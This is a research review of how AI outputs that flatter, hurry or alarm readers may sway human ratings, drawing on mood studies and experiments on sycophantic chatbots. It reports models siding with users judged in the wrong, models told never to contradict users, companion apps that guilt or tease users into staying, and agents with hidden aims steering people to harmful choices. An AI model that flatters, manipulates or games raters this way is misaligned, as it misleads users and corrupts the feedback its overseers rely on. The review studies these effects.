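A feeling can affect a verdict without counting as evidence for it. Schwarz proposes that bad moods signal a problem and lead people to examine details, while good moods signal that all is well and let them rely on general knowledge and habit. Researchers usually test this by giving people either strong or weak arguments, since only the strong ones should persuade a careful reader. In studies where the message opposed people's existing views, only the strong arguments persuaded sad readers, while strong and weak arguments persuaded happy readers about equally.

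Herbert Bless and colleagues found a similar difference in memory when they had people listen to a story about a restaurant visit while working on a concentration test. Happy listeners more often wrongly remembered typical restaurant events that were not in the story, because they filled in the story from general knowledge. They also did better on the concentration test, presumably because following the story took less effort. Happy people could still attend to detail when the task required it, and in other studies, instructions to examine the arguments removed the effect of mood.

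Praise could raise the scores of sound and unsound answers alike if it worked only by making the rater count a pleasant feeling in the answer's favor. But if it makes the rater check less, it should help an unsound answer most, because careful checking would find more wrong with it. A low mood could even make the verdict more accurate by making the rater more thorough, although felt urgency may reduce checking instead.

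Readers can become less careful in checking a text without any change in how they feel. Schwarz cites an experiment in which Soldat and Sinclair printed arguments on coloured paper. Only strong arguments persuaded readers on blue paper, while strong and weak arguments were similarly persuasive on red paper. The title of their article states that such cues can work without affecting mood. A cheerful tone might therefore make a rater less careful without making them more cheerful, in which case the wording would have its effect directly rather than through the rater's state.

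### When the output is the source of the feeling

The students in the soundproofed room recovered their usual judgment by tracing their gloom, wrongly, to the room. That remedy depends on the source lying outside the thing judged. Applied to a feeling that the output causes, the argument runs as follows:

1. People count a feeling as evidence about the thing they are judging unless they have a reason not to.
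2. The reason they normally find is that the feeling came from something else.
3. A feeling caused by the output did not come from something else.
4. A rater who correctly traces such a feeling therefore lacks the normal reason to set it aside, and will tend to count it.

The claim that people count their feelings by default is well supported, but it seems to hold only for many people in many conditions, not for everyone. In the exam experiments, mood had no reliable effect on distracted students who had no stake in the matter, perhaps because they never noticed their mood. The 1983 laboratory study supports the claim for sadness but not for happiness. The evidence for pleasant feelings comes from other studies, most of which compared happy people with sad ones.

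An experiment by Schwarz, Servay and Kumpf (1985) comes closest to testing the argument directly, because the text itself, a frightening message, caused the feeling. They gave people a pill and told some of them that it had arousing side effects. Schwarz reports that the message had no effect on these people's attitudes, because they blamed the pill for their fear. The message had a greater effect than usual on people who expected the pill to calm them. The people who discounted their fear were wrong about its source. If they had traced it to the message, they would have had no reason to discount it.

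People give a feeling less weight when it seems irrelevant to the question, as well as when they attribute it to an outside source. Schwarz cites research by Michel Pham in which feelings mattered more when people judged how enjoyable an activity would be than when they judged its value for academic achievement. Similarly, a rater scoring factual accuracy could notice that a joke had amused them and set the amusement aside as irrelevant to accuracy. A rater asked only which of two answers is better has much less basis for doing this.

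Whether the feeling came from "something else" also depends on what the rater thinks they are judging. The compliment to the planner is part of the output but not part of its assessment of the rent, the savings or the customers. A rater could treat the compliment as an outside source, like music playing in the room, if they think they are judging only that assessment, but not if they think they are judging the whole reply. The rating instructions may specify which to judge, though a person clicking a thumbs-up button usually has none.

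If raters regard the feeling as relevant, thinking harder may not protect them. In the simple formula above, a rater who never discounts is influenced with probability a, which keeps rising as they think more. Albarracín and Kumkale expected this pattern for the arguments in a newsletter, which most readers consider relevant, but they did not test it for feelings the newsletter caused. The prediction is worth testing because asking raters to be more careful is an obvious precaution. It might reduce the effect of a mood left over from the morning commute but do little about one caused by the answer they are rating.

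A good reply to the argument is that people often discount feelings they think someone provoked on purpose, even when they know where those feelings came from. A shopper may enjoy a salesman's compliment but ignore it when choosing a coat, because the salesman would have said the same about any coat. This suggests a better general rule than checking whether a feeling came from an outside source, namely that a feeling is poor evidence about a thing if it would have been just as strong had the thing been worse. Research on insincere praise bears directly on whether people apply this rule to flattery.

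*The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* offers indirect support. Its combined analysis of several experiments found that people discounted humorous messages more than serious ones. Humour did not directly make their attitudes agree more with the message, though the analysis suggests that two opposing processes may have hidden an overall effect. But these readers dismissed the message as a joke, which is different from accepting its content and setting aside their amusement.

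The reply also depends on the rater noticing the feeling, suspecting its purpose and being able to remove its influence, and any of these can fail. Västfjäll and colleagues cite a study in which chronically anxious people, and people who pay little attention to their feelings, relied on their mood even when its source was obvious. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Regulatory Focus and Emotions on Information Preferences*, making the source of an emotion obvious stopped the emotion from affecting the preferences people stated, but not those measured implicitly. The feeling itself also seems to persist when people know its source, since recordings of facial muscles still show it.

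A rater who discounts the feeling a text causes may also go too far. Schwarz notes that people with little other information often adjust their first judgment by guesswork, and usually overcorrect. A rater who distrusts flattery could then mark down a sound answer because it opened with a compliment. Alarming language is harder to judge, because a true warning can frighten people too. A planner who dismisses all fear as manipulation may overlook the fact that the savings will last only five months.

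## Flattery

An AI system can flatter the bicycle-shop planner by praising them as a person, for example by saying that "few first-time owners think this carefully." It can also agree with an opinion of theirs, such as that a long lease is safer than a short one, or approve of something they have done, such as leaving a steady job before finding premises. Studies of sycophancy often group praise, agreement and approval together, partly because a model instructed to please its user tends to do all three. But they could raise a rating for different reasons, some of which don't involve the rater's mood.

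### Praise, agreement and approval

Of the three, praise seems the most likely to work through mood, because a compliment is pleasant to read and contains almost no information about the rent, the savings or the customers. But it can also change beliefs. A planner who comes to think of themselves as unusually careful will have more confidence in the plan, so a favorable answer about it will seem more accurate to them. They may also decide that the system is perceptive for noticing how careful they are. Any increase in the rating that comes from these beliefs is a direct effect of the praise.

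Agreement can raise a rating without giving any pleasure. Suppose the planner is 80% sure that a long lease is the right choice. They think the system is equally likely to be good at such questions, and right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. A good system would recommend the long lease with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while a coin toss would do so with probability 0.5. If the system does recommend the long lease, the chance that it is a good system rises from 50% to

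0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) ≈ 60%

If it recommends a short lease, the chance falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5) ≈ 34%. Given what they know, a planner with no feelings about the matter would therefore rightly think better of the system that agreed.

This reasoning fails if the system agrees with everyone, because its agreement is then just as likely whether or not it is any good. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an everyday example. Someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer will probably get an affirming reply, and so will someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. A user normally asks only one of these questions, so they can't see that the chatbot would have affirmed the other too.

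Approving of a person's conduct could change both their feelings and their beliefs. People tend to ask about things they have done when they are unsure they acted well, so hearing that they did may bring relief. It may also convince them that they were right and make the system seem fair for saying so.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy differently, by whether the system validates a user's factual claims, evaluations or feelings. Telling the planner that anyone would be anxious about such a decision validates a feeling without praising them, agreeing with an opinion or approving of an action. Du and colleagues also distinguish flattery from deception, since a flattering statement can get the facts right and exaggerate only the evaluation.

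Praise is also easier to isolate in an experiment than agreement or approval. A tester can delete a compliment without changing any claim about the business plan. Agreement and approval are themselves claims, so removing them changes the advice, as when an answer no longer recommends the long lease. An experiment that compares agreement with disagreement therefore measures the combined effect of the pleasure of agreement and the content of the advice.

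### Being told one was in the right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how people are affected when AI approves of their conduct. They drew on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In a preliminary study of 2,000 posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong, 11 AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

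For the first two experiments, the researchers chose four such posts in which OpenAI's model GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply had a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. The second, with 801 people, also varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI system had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

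The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were after approval than after disapproval. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
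| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

After approval, participants gave quality ratings about 9 to 15% higher and were 10 to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. They also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. After disapproval, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approval.

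These figures compare approving replies with disapproving ones. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in quality ratings may therefore come from participants marking down replies that told them they were wrong. In the first two experiments, the disapproving reply also matched the forum's consensus. A participant who rated the approving reply more highly therefore preferred the less widely accepted judgment, though nobody can prove that judgment false.

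Several results suggest that beliefs account for at least part of the increase. A warm tone had no significant effect on quality ratings, so people may not have been responding mainly to pleasant wording. Participants rated the same replies 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written them, so a belief about the source can change a score by as much as approval did in the first experiment. Approval also influenced people's view of their own conduct more when they considered the adviser objective. Many participants described the approving systems as "objective" or "honest", although these systems had simply taken their side.

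The increase was no larger when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's. If it came mainly from relief, a real conflict should have produced more relief and a bigger rise in ratings. The result is only weak evidence against an effect through mood, because the live experiment also differed in length and in how the model expressed its view. But it suggests the effect might reach paid labellers, who often rate answers written for another person.

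The preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions that participants in two of the experiments answered after reading or chatting. The questions covered trust, rightness, willingness to repair, likelihood of return, quality, personality and attitudes to AI, but not mood. Participants also wrote down their impressions of the response before rating it, so a brief lift in mood could have faded by the time they gave their ratings. The higher ratings could have come from a change in the rater's state, but these experiments do not show that they did.

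### More flattery than a model's usual level

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people rate a more flattering system higher than an ordinary one, as they should if they simply like being flattered. They compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no added instructions, and the other three had different standing instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement, the mildly sycophantic version to affirm the user first and raise concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic version never to say that the user was wrong.

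The researchers first measured how the versions behaved on standard tests. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for a wrong one.

| Version | Accuracy on general knowledge, no pressure | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Replies that validated the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 50.1% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 78.4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 94.3% |
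| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 94.3% |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so accuracy can be compared between versions within a column but not across columns. All four versions had about the same level of knowledge, but they differed greatly in how readily they gave up a correct answer.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of the versions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than the other three, and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

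The policy questions have no agreed answer, so this was not a choice between right and wrong answers. The accuracy figures come from separate conversations with a simulated user. A further 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Another AI model gave their final emails similar grades for quality whichever version they had used.

Ratings may have stayed flat above the baseline because the baseline was already flattering enough. It agreed with users' stated views on 72 to 80% of items in three tests, where a model that ignored those views would score about 50%. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. Or people may dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy being flattered, which would have lowered the ratings of the objective version but not the other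 three. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a small benefit from extra flattery.

The objective version was instructed to correct errors directly, skip unnecessary praise and be brief. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. The questionnaire covered respect, trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction with the conversation, but not how participants felt. Satisfaction may reflect a good mood, but it is also a rating of the conversation, so it cannot be separate evidence that mood caused the rating.

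A larger experiment found that extra flattery can lower ratings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and in some rounds they then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. This version was also more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 types of decision.

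Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as flattering as people want.

The loss of useful information could also explain the result. The ordinary chatbot made participants more accurate on questions with a correct answer, and on average it moved their decisions away from their initial leanings, even though its arguments favoured those leanings. A more one-sided chatbot leaves out more considerations that people hadn't thought of. If its flattery improved their mood, the benefit was too small to outweigh whatever made it less useful. The experiment measured enjoyment of the chatbot rather than mood, but the fall in enjoyment fits poorly with the idea that more flattery always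 pleases people more.

### Enjoyment, mood and feeling understood

Some studies come closer to separating how much people enjoy flattery from how it changes their beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots that either supported or challenged their views. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots, and brief conversations with them made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The researchers attribute the enjoyment to validation and the change in attitudes to a one-sided presentation of facts.

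This division suggests that a chatbot could be pleasant without being persuasive, or the reverse. Enjoyment alone would not explain a high rating, because participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A rater who believes this has a reason to favour the sycophantic chatbot whatever their mood. The study's abstract reports enjoyment but no separate measure of mood. Enjoyment is an opinion about the conversation, whereas mood could also affect opinions about other things.

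Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study of attitudes to self-driving vehicles by Sun and Wang, who found that an AI system gained trust when it agreed with people without flattering them. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a planner reasonably thinks better of a system that shares their opinion.

The most direct evidence on mood comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Across five studies with 3,075 people, they compared a chatbot instructed to affirm users' views with a neutral one. For the neutral replies, a model answered with no instruction to take sides, and a second pass removed any remaining validating or affirming language. This is close to a plain version, but the researchers generated the sycophantic replies separately, so the advice could differ too. They found that the sycophantic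 advice was more focused on the user and less considerate of other people.

In one study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots and rated the support it gave. Users of the sycophantic chatbot gave it higher scores for recognising their strengths (by 0.73 standard deviations) and for understanding and care (by 0.54), but their ratings of its practical advice and new perspectives were no different from those of the neutral chatbot's users. If an app asked only for an overall rating, a user could give a high score for feeling supported and a developer could read it as a sign of good advice.

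A longer study followed 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, and found them more helpful, than users of the neutral one did. The difference in how they felt is good evidence that the sycophantic chatbot changed its users' state, which might in turn have led them to find the conversations more helpful.

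However, the researchers did not report whether the better mood caused the higher helpfulness ratings. They instead analyzed how willing people were to seek personal advice from the chatbot compared with friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller for users of the sycophantic chatbot. A mediation analysis attributed 59% of this difference to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to positive mood. These shares total 141%, so they cannot be added together. The estimate for mood was imprecise, with a confidence interval that ran from just above zero to twice the estimate.

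The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but did not randomize their moods, so someone who received useful advice may have felt better because they had already judged it useful. Feeling understood is also ambiguous, since it could be a warm feeling or a belief that the chatbot has grasped the situation. The study therefore supports both steps of the effect, that a chatbot's output changes the rater's state and that this state changes the rater's judgment. For the second step, there is some evidence that mood affects whom people want to consult, but the study does not establish that mood raised anyone's rating of quality.

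In another of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. The sycophantic one was the chatbot that 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to, well above the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People could therefore prefer the flattering chatbot without believing that its advice was better, and a developer who recorded only their choice would miss this.

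Differences in the amount of flattery and the type of task may explain why this preference did not appear in the experiments where extra flattery brought no benefit or did harm. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one from which they had removed affirming language, whereas Naveed and Fain, and Conlon and Schwardmann, increased flattery beyond what a model normally produces. Ratings could rise until an answer is about as warm as an ordinary one, then level off and eventually fall as flattery increases. The tasks also differed. People who describe a painful friendship may want support, while people deciding how to invest money may want arguments they have not considered. None of these experiments varied the amount of flattery in small steps on the same task, which would be the clearest way to test these explanations.

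### Flattery that people recognise

According to Du and colleagues, earlier studies found that flattery from computers improved people's mood and their evaluations even when they recognised that the feedback was insincere or inaccurate. The improvement in mood is unsurprising, since a compliment can be pleasant without being true. The higher evaluations are harder to explain. People may discount flattery that they see through, as a shopper might discount a salesman's compliment, but these findings suggest that recognising flattery does not always stop it from influencing a verdict.

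Those results make an effect through mood more plausible than the experiments on agreement do. People who know that a compliment is unrelated to their performance have little reason to believe that they did well or that the computer judges people accurately, so pleasure is a more likely explanation for the higher evaluations. But Du and colleagues suggest that people may respond to computers as they would to other people, out of habit, and so like a computer that flatters them. Mood and evaluation could also rise together without either causing the other.

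Knowing that an AI system wrote a reply is not enough to recognise flattery in it. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who believed that a reply came from an AI system trusted it less than those who attributed it to a person, but its approval influenced them just as much. The label did not tell them that the writer would have taken anyone's side. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might change their preferences if they could see the sycophancy itself, much as they lose trust in a friend whose support turns out to be insincere. A user could see it by submitting the same dispute from the other person's point of view. In a test of this kind by Naveed and Fain, the strongly sycophantic version cleared both sides of a conflict in 63% of 1,591 cases, compared with 25% for the baseline and 19% for the objective version.

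## Urgency and alarm

In the urgent version of the bicycle-shop answer, the AI tells the planner to decide tonight, and in the alarming version it warns of ruin. Neither message is pleasant to read, so if they raise a rating, they probably do it differently from a compliment. Hurry could make a rater miss an answer's faults, and fear could make the answer seem important. There is reasonable evidence that hurried or agitated people decide differently, but much less that a text can hurry or frighten its reader enough to raise its rating.

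### Real limits, claimed deadlines and felt hurry

People use "time pressure" to mean three things. A real time limit is a fact about the situation, such as a landlord who will let the shop to someone else on Friday. A claimed deadline is a statement, true or false, that such a limit exists. Felt time pressure is part of the rater's state. Each can occur without the others. Someone who wants the shop may feel relaxed because nobody has told them about Friday, or rushed by a deadline that the AI system invented.

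A claimed deadline is easy to add, and fraudsters often use one. The review *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* cites Fischer and colleagues, who found four common features of online fraud messages: the promise of high returns, a claim to official status, social influence such as friendliness or favours, and a scarce or urgent opportunity. Because these features often appear together, it is hard to tell from a fraud's success how much the urgency contributed.

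A deadline can also reduce checking without making anyone feel hurried. A calm planner who believes that the shop will be gone tomorrow has a good reason to stop comparing leases tonight. This is a direct effect of the deadline because it works through a belief. In a real emergency, checking less is also the right response. A planner who feels hurried may instead check less because they can't concentrate, even if they doubt the deadline.

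A simple example shows why less checking matters for ratings. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, one of which is wrong. A rater gives it 3 if they find the mistake and 7 if they don't. If they check n claims at random, they find the mistake with probability n/10, so the average score is

7 − 4 × n/10

In this example, a rater who checks all ten claims gives a flawed answer a score of 3, while raters who stop after three claims give it 5.8 on average. All of them give 7 to an answer with no mistakes. Hurry therefore raises the flawed answer's score by 2.8 points and doesn't change the score of the one with no mistakes.

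### Overall liking under a clock

People in a hurry may rely more on their general impression to reach a verdict. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, call this use of an overall good or bad feeling the affect heuristic, which is quicker than weighing advantages against disadvantages. Following earlier work by Maule and Svenson, they write that people who think time is short might use it more because their arousal rises, which makes feelings more prominent, and because watching the time leaves them less attention for analysis.

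The researchers tested this with judgments of risk and benefit. They argue that risky activities tend to be more beneficial in the real world, because people would ban anything that was both dangerous and useless. But people usually think that beneficial things are safe. Overall liking would explain this, because someone who likes mobile phones will rate them as both more useful and less risky than someone who dislikes them. The more people rely on liking, the more negative the correlation between their risk and benefit ratings should be.

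In the first experiment, 54 psychology students rated 23 activities and technologies, such as cars and chemical plants, once for risk and once for benefit. For 28 of them, a clock on the screen ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. The other 26 took as long as they liked. The groups' average times per item differed by only about a second, at roughly 4.4 seconds with the clock and 5.5 seconds without it.

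| Relation between risk and benefit ratings | With the clock | Without the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across people, averaged over the 23 items | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| Items with a significant negative correlation | 13 | 2 |
| Correlation across items for each person, averaged over people | −0.45 | −0.33 |

The clearest case was alcoholic drinks, where the correlation across people was −0.71 with the clock and 0.07 without it. However, only five items individually showed a significant difference between the groups. The difference in the last row, which leaves out two extreme items, only approached significance. With so few students, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Their direction is still informative, because the correlations were stronger with the clock, and they should have been weaker if it had simply made people click more carelessly.

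The students who had no time limit also showed weaker correlations than people in an earlier American study. Finucane and colleagues suggest that the Americans may have felt some time pressure because they worked through the ratings quickly as part of a longer session. Labellers seem to work in a similar way. If time pressure has the same effect on ratings of AI outputs, a hurried labeller's scores for accuracy, clarity and usefulness would rise and fall together, depending on how much they liked the answer. This would help an answer that opened with a compliment, but might hurt an alarming one, which people may dislike.

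A second experiment, with no time limit, tested whether information about a technology's risks would change people's judgment of its benefits, and vice versa. The researchers gave 213 students short texts about the risks or benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text contained nothing about benefits. Across all the texts, the intended judgment changed in only half of cases. In 45% of those cases, the other judgment moved in the direction expected if both depended on how much students liked the technology, and in 23% it moved the opposite way.

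The researchers did not measure how the texts made students feel, so part of the result could come from inference rather than emotion. A reader might reason that an industry with a good safety record is well run and therefore probably productive. The students also rated the technologies rather than the texts. Texts about high risks lowered the perceived benefits of all three technologies, but a student might have thought less of nuclear power and more of the text that warned them about it. Similarly, frightening language could lower the planner's opinion of the lease while raising their opinion of the answer.

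### Fast and slow judgments of text

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) compared quick and slow judgments of short news texts in *Interrupting the Chain*, a study of disinformation. The 504 participants read texts written by people or by language models, and judged who or what had written each one and whether it was real or fake news. The researchers split the 2,438 judgments at the median time of 34 seconds.

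| Correct judgments | 34 seconds or less | More than 34 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Human or machine author | 47.8% | 56.4% |
| Real or fake news | 67.3% | 74.1% |

Slower judgments were more accurate on both questions, but Loth and colleagues warn that this comparison is descriptive and exploratory. Most people made several judgments, and the researchers did not run a test that accounts for this. There was also no time limit, so people who took longer may have been more interested or better informed, or may have happened to get texts with more clues. The study therefore doesn't show that the fast judges felt hurried or would have done better with more time. The researchers propose adding a short delay before people share a text, but say their data only motivate this idea and do not prove that it works.

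The paper also emphasizes that fast judgments of authorship were 47.8% accurate, below the 50% expected from guessing. With about 1,200 judgments in each half, chance could explain the difference.

Accuracy at telling real news from fake also fell as people judged more items, from 71.2% in their first ten judgments to 60.9% in their 21st to 30th. Fatigue could explain this, but participants averaged fewer than five judgments each, so the later figure comes from a small and unusually persistent group. Accuracy on authorship stayed at about 56% throughout.

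### Arousal and misleading advertisements

Unlike hurry, alarm could affect a rater's judgment even when the rater has plenty of time. Some of the evidence comes from research on fraud. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2024) write in *Heightened Emotional States Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults* that fraudsters often try to provoke strong emotions, and that high-arousal states, such as excitement and anger, lead to riskier decisions than calmer states do.

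In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2018) used a laboratory task to make some participants excited and others angry, while a third group stayed calm. The participants, aged either 65 to 85 or 30 to 40, then responded to misleading advertisements. In all three groups, older people were more willing to buy than younger people. The paper suggests postponing financial decisions until one is calm.

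In an earlier analysis, excitement and anger both made older adults more eager to buy the advertised products but did not make the advertisements seem more credible to them, according to Stanford News' *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions like anger*. CBS News adds that calm older adults, like younger adults in every group, were more willing to buy when they found an advertisement credible. Among excited or angry older adults, there was no significant link between credibility and willingness to buy. The earlier analysis found no effect of arousal on younger adults, but the title of the 2018 paper includes them, so the evidence about age is unsettled.

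Both excitement and anger had this effect, which suggests that arousal mattered more than whether the feeling was pleasant. The result also shows a difference between judging a text and deciding to act on it. If the same holds for AI outputs, an agitated rater might score accuracy honestly and still approve an action they would have refused when calm. Someone who approves an AI agent's payments is more like the buyer than like a labeller scoring accuracy.

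The arousal in this experiment came from a laboratory task, not from the advertisements. The same advertisement had more effect on an aroused reader, which is evidence of state sensitivity. The experiment doesn't show that an advertisement could produce the arousal itself, and it didn't test for excitation transfer within a single text.

### Farewells that keep people talking

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examines emotional pressure that comes from AI outputs. Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and some users say goodbye before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first had a language model chat with each of six popular apps and say goodbye 200 times. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user, for example by acting hurt or hinting at something the user would miss.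 The share ranged from 13.5% to 59%. The sixth app, designed for mental wellbeing, never did this.

The researchers then tested replies of this kind in an experiment with 1,161 people. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye message. They then received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average further messages |
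|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist only for the user and need them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the control did. To find out why, the researchers asked participants how angry, curious or guilty they had felt right after the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" reply, which the researchers classify as an appeal to the fear of missing out. Anger helped explain why people who got the manipulative replies sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed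 longer. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any effect.

It is surprising that the companion that claimed to need the user did not elicit guilt. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that 15 minutes is too short for people to form a bond in which guilt arises. They also did not measure fear, even though one of the replies is called "fear of missing out". That reply held back a piece of information, and the people who stayed did so mostly to find out what it was.

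The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, and they asked about feelings only after the conversation had ended. Someone who had stayed for several minutes to hear "one more thing" might have inferred afterwards that they had been curious. Politeness also played a part. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written something further, and in 43% of them the user replied courteously. People can be polite to a chatbot out of habit, without any particular feeling, so some of the effect may not have come from a change in the person's state.

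A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people gives firmer support for curiosity as the explanation. It compared a manipulative "one more thing" reply with a neutral goodbye, after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The manipulative reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left expected enjoyment at about 57. It worked equally well after both conversation lengths, so it did not depend on much of a relationship with the companion.

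Staying in a conversation is also a poor sign of approval. In three quarters of the 250 conversations, people repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measured only time spent in the app would count the time they spent objecting as extra use.

### Advice from an agent with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems could lead people to harmful choices. They gave 233 people imaginary problems to discuss with an AI agent. Some problems were financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the agent for at least ten turns.

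All three agents used GPT-4o. The first tried to help the user. The second, a manipulative agent, had a hidden instruction to promote a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics to choose from, including guilt, charm and urgency. The table gives the share of cases in which people moved to a harmful option.

| Type of problem | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
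|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8% for the helpful agent, but the gap is large in both sets. A hidden aim had a large effect, and the list of tactics added almost nothing to it.

The comparison doesn't show that emotional tactics are ineffective, because the agent without the list could still invent its own. It had information about the participant's personality and instructions to consider the person's emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, so it may have used much the same tactics as the agent with the list. The researchers report the frequency of each tactic only for the agent with the list.

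That agent rarely used urgency, which appeared in 3.0% of its replies about financial problems and 0.3% of its replies about emotional ones. It used guilt in 2.4% of financial replies and 5.1% of emotional ones. Its most common tactic was to create pleasant feelings, which it did in 30% and 46% of replies, respectively. The experiment is good evidence that an AI system can steer people's choices in conversation, but it provides very little evidence about urgency or alarm.

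### Emotional appeals with little effect

Emotional writing doesn't always change what people do. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had 1,654 American parents read about two possible climates in 2050, one after strong action on climate change and one after little. Some read a factual report. Others read nearly the same content in an AI-written letter from a person living in 2050, or in a letter that seemed to come from their own child as an adult.

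Both letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letter and 0.54 for the child's. But support for climate policies hardly changed, with differences of 0.01 and 0.05 on a seven-point scale. Parents who had read a letter were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to donate a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees, but that difference could easily be chance.

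One possible reason is that the letters also had an opposite effect, since parents who read them thought the better future was less likely than parents who read the report did. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive. The comparison is also weaker because the main results include only people who opened both scenarios, about two thirds of those who passed the other checks. This left 659 people in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would otherwise have prevented.

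The study is more useful for separating induced shift from state sensitivity. Parents who felt more fear about climate change supported the policies more strongly, but the letters did not make parents more afraid or guilty. This suggests that vivid writing about danger doesn't necessarily alarm readers. The study doesn't show what would have happened if the letters had caused fear.

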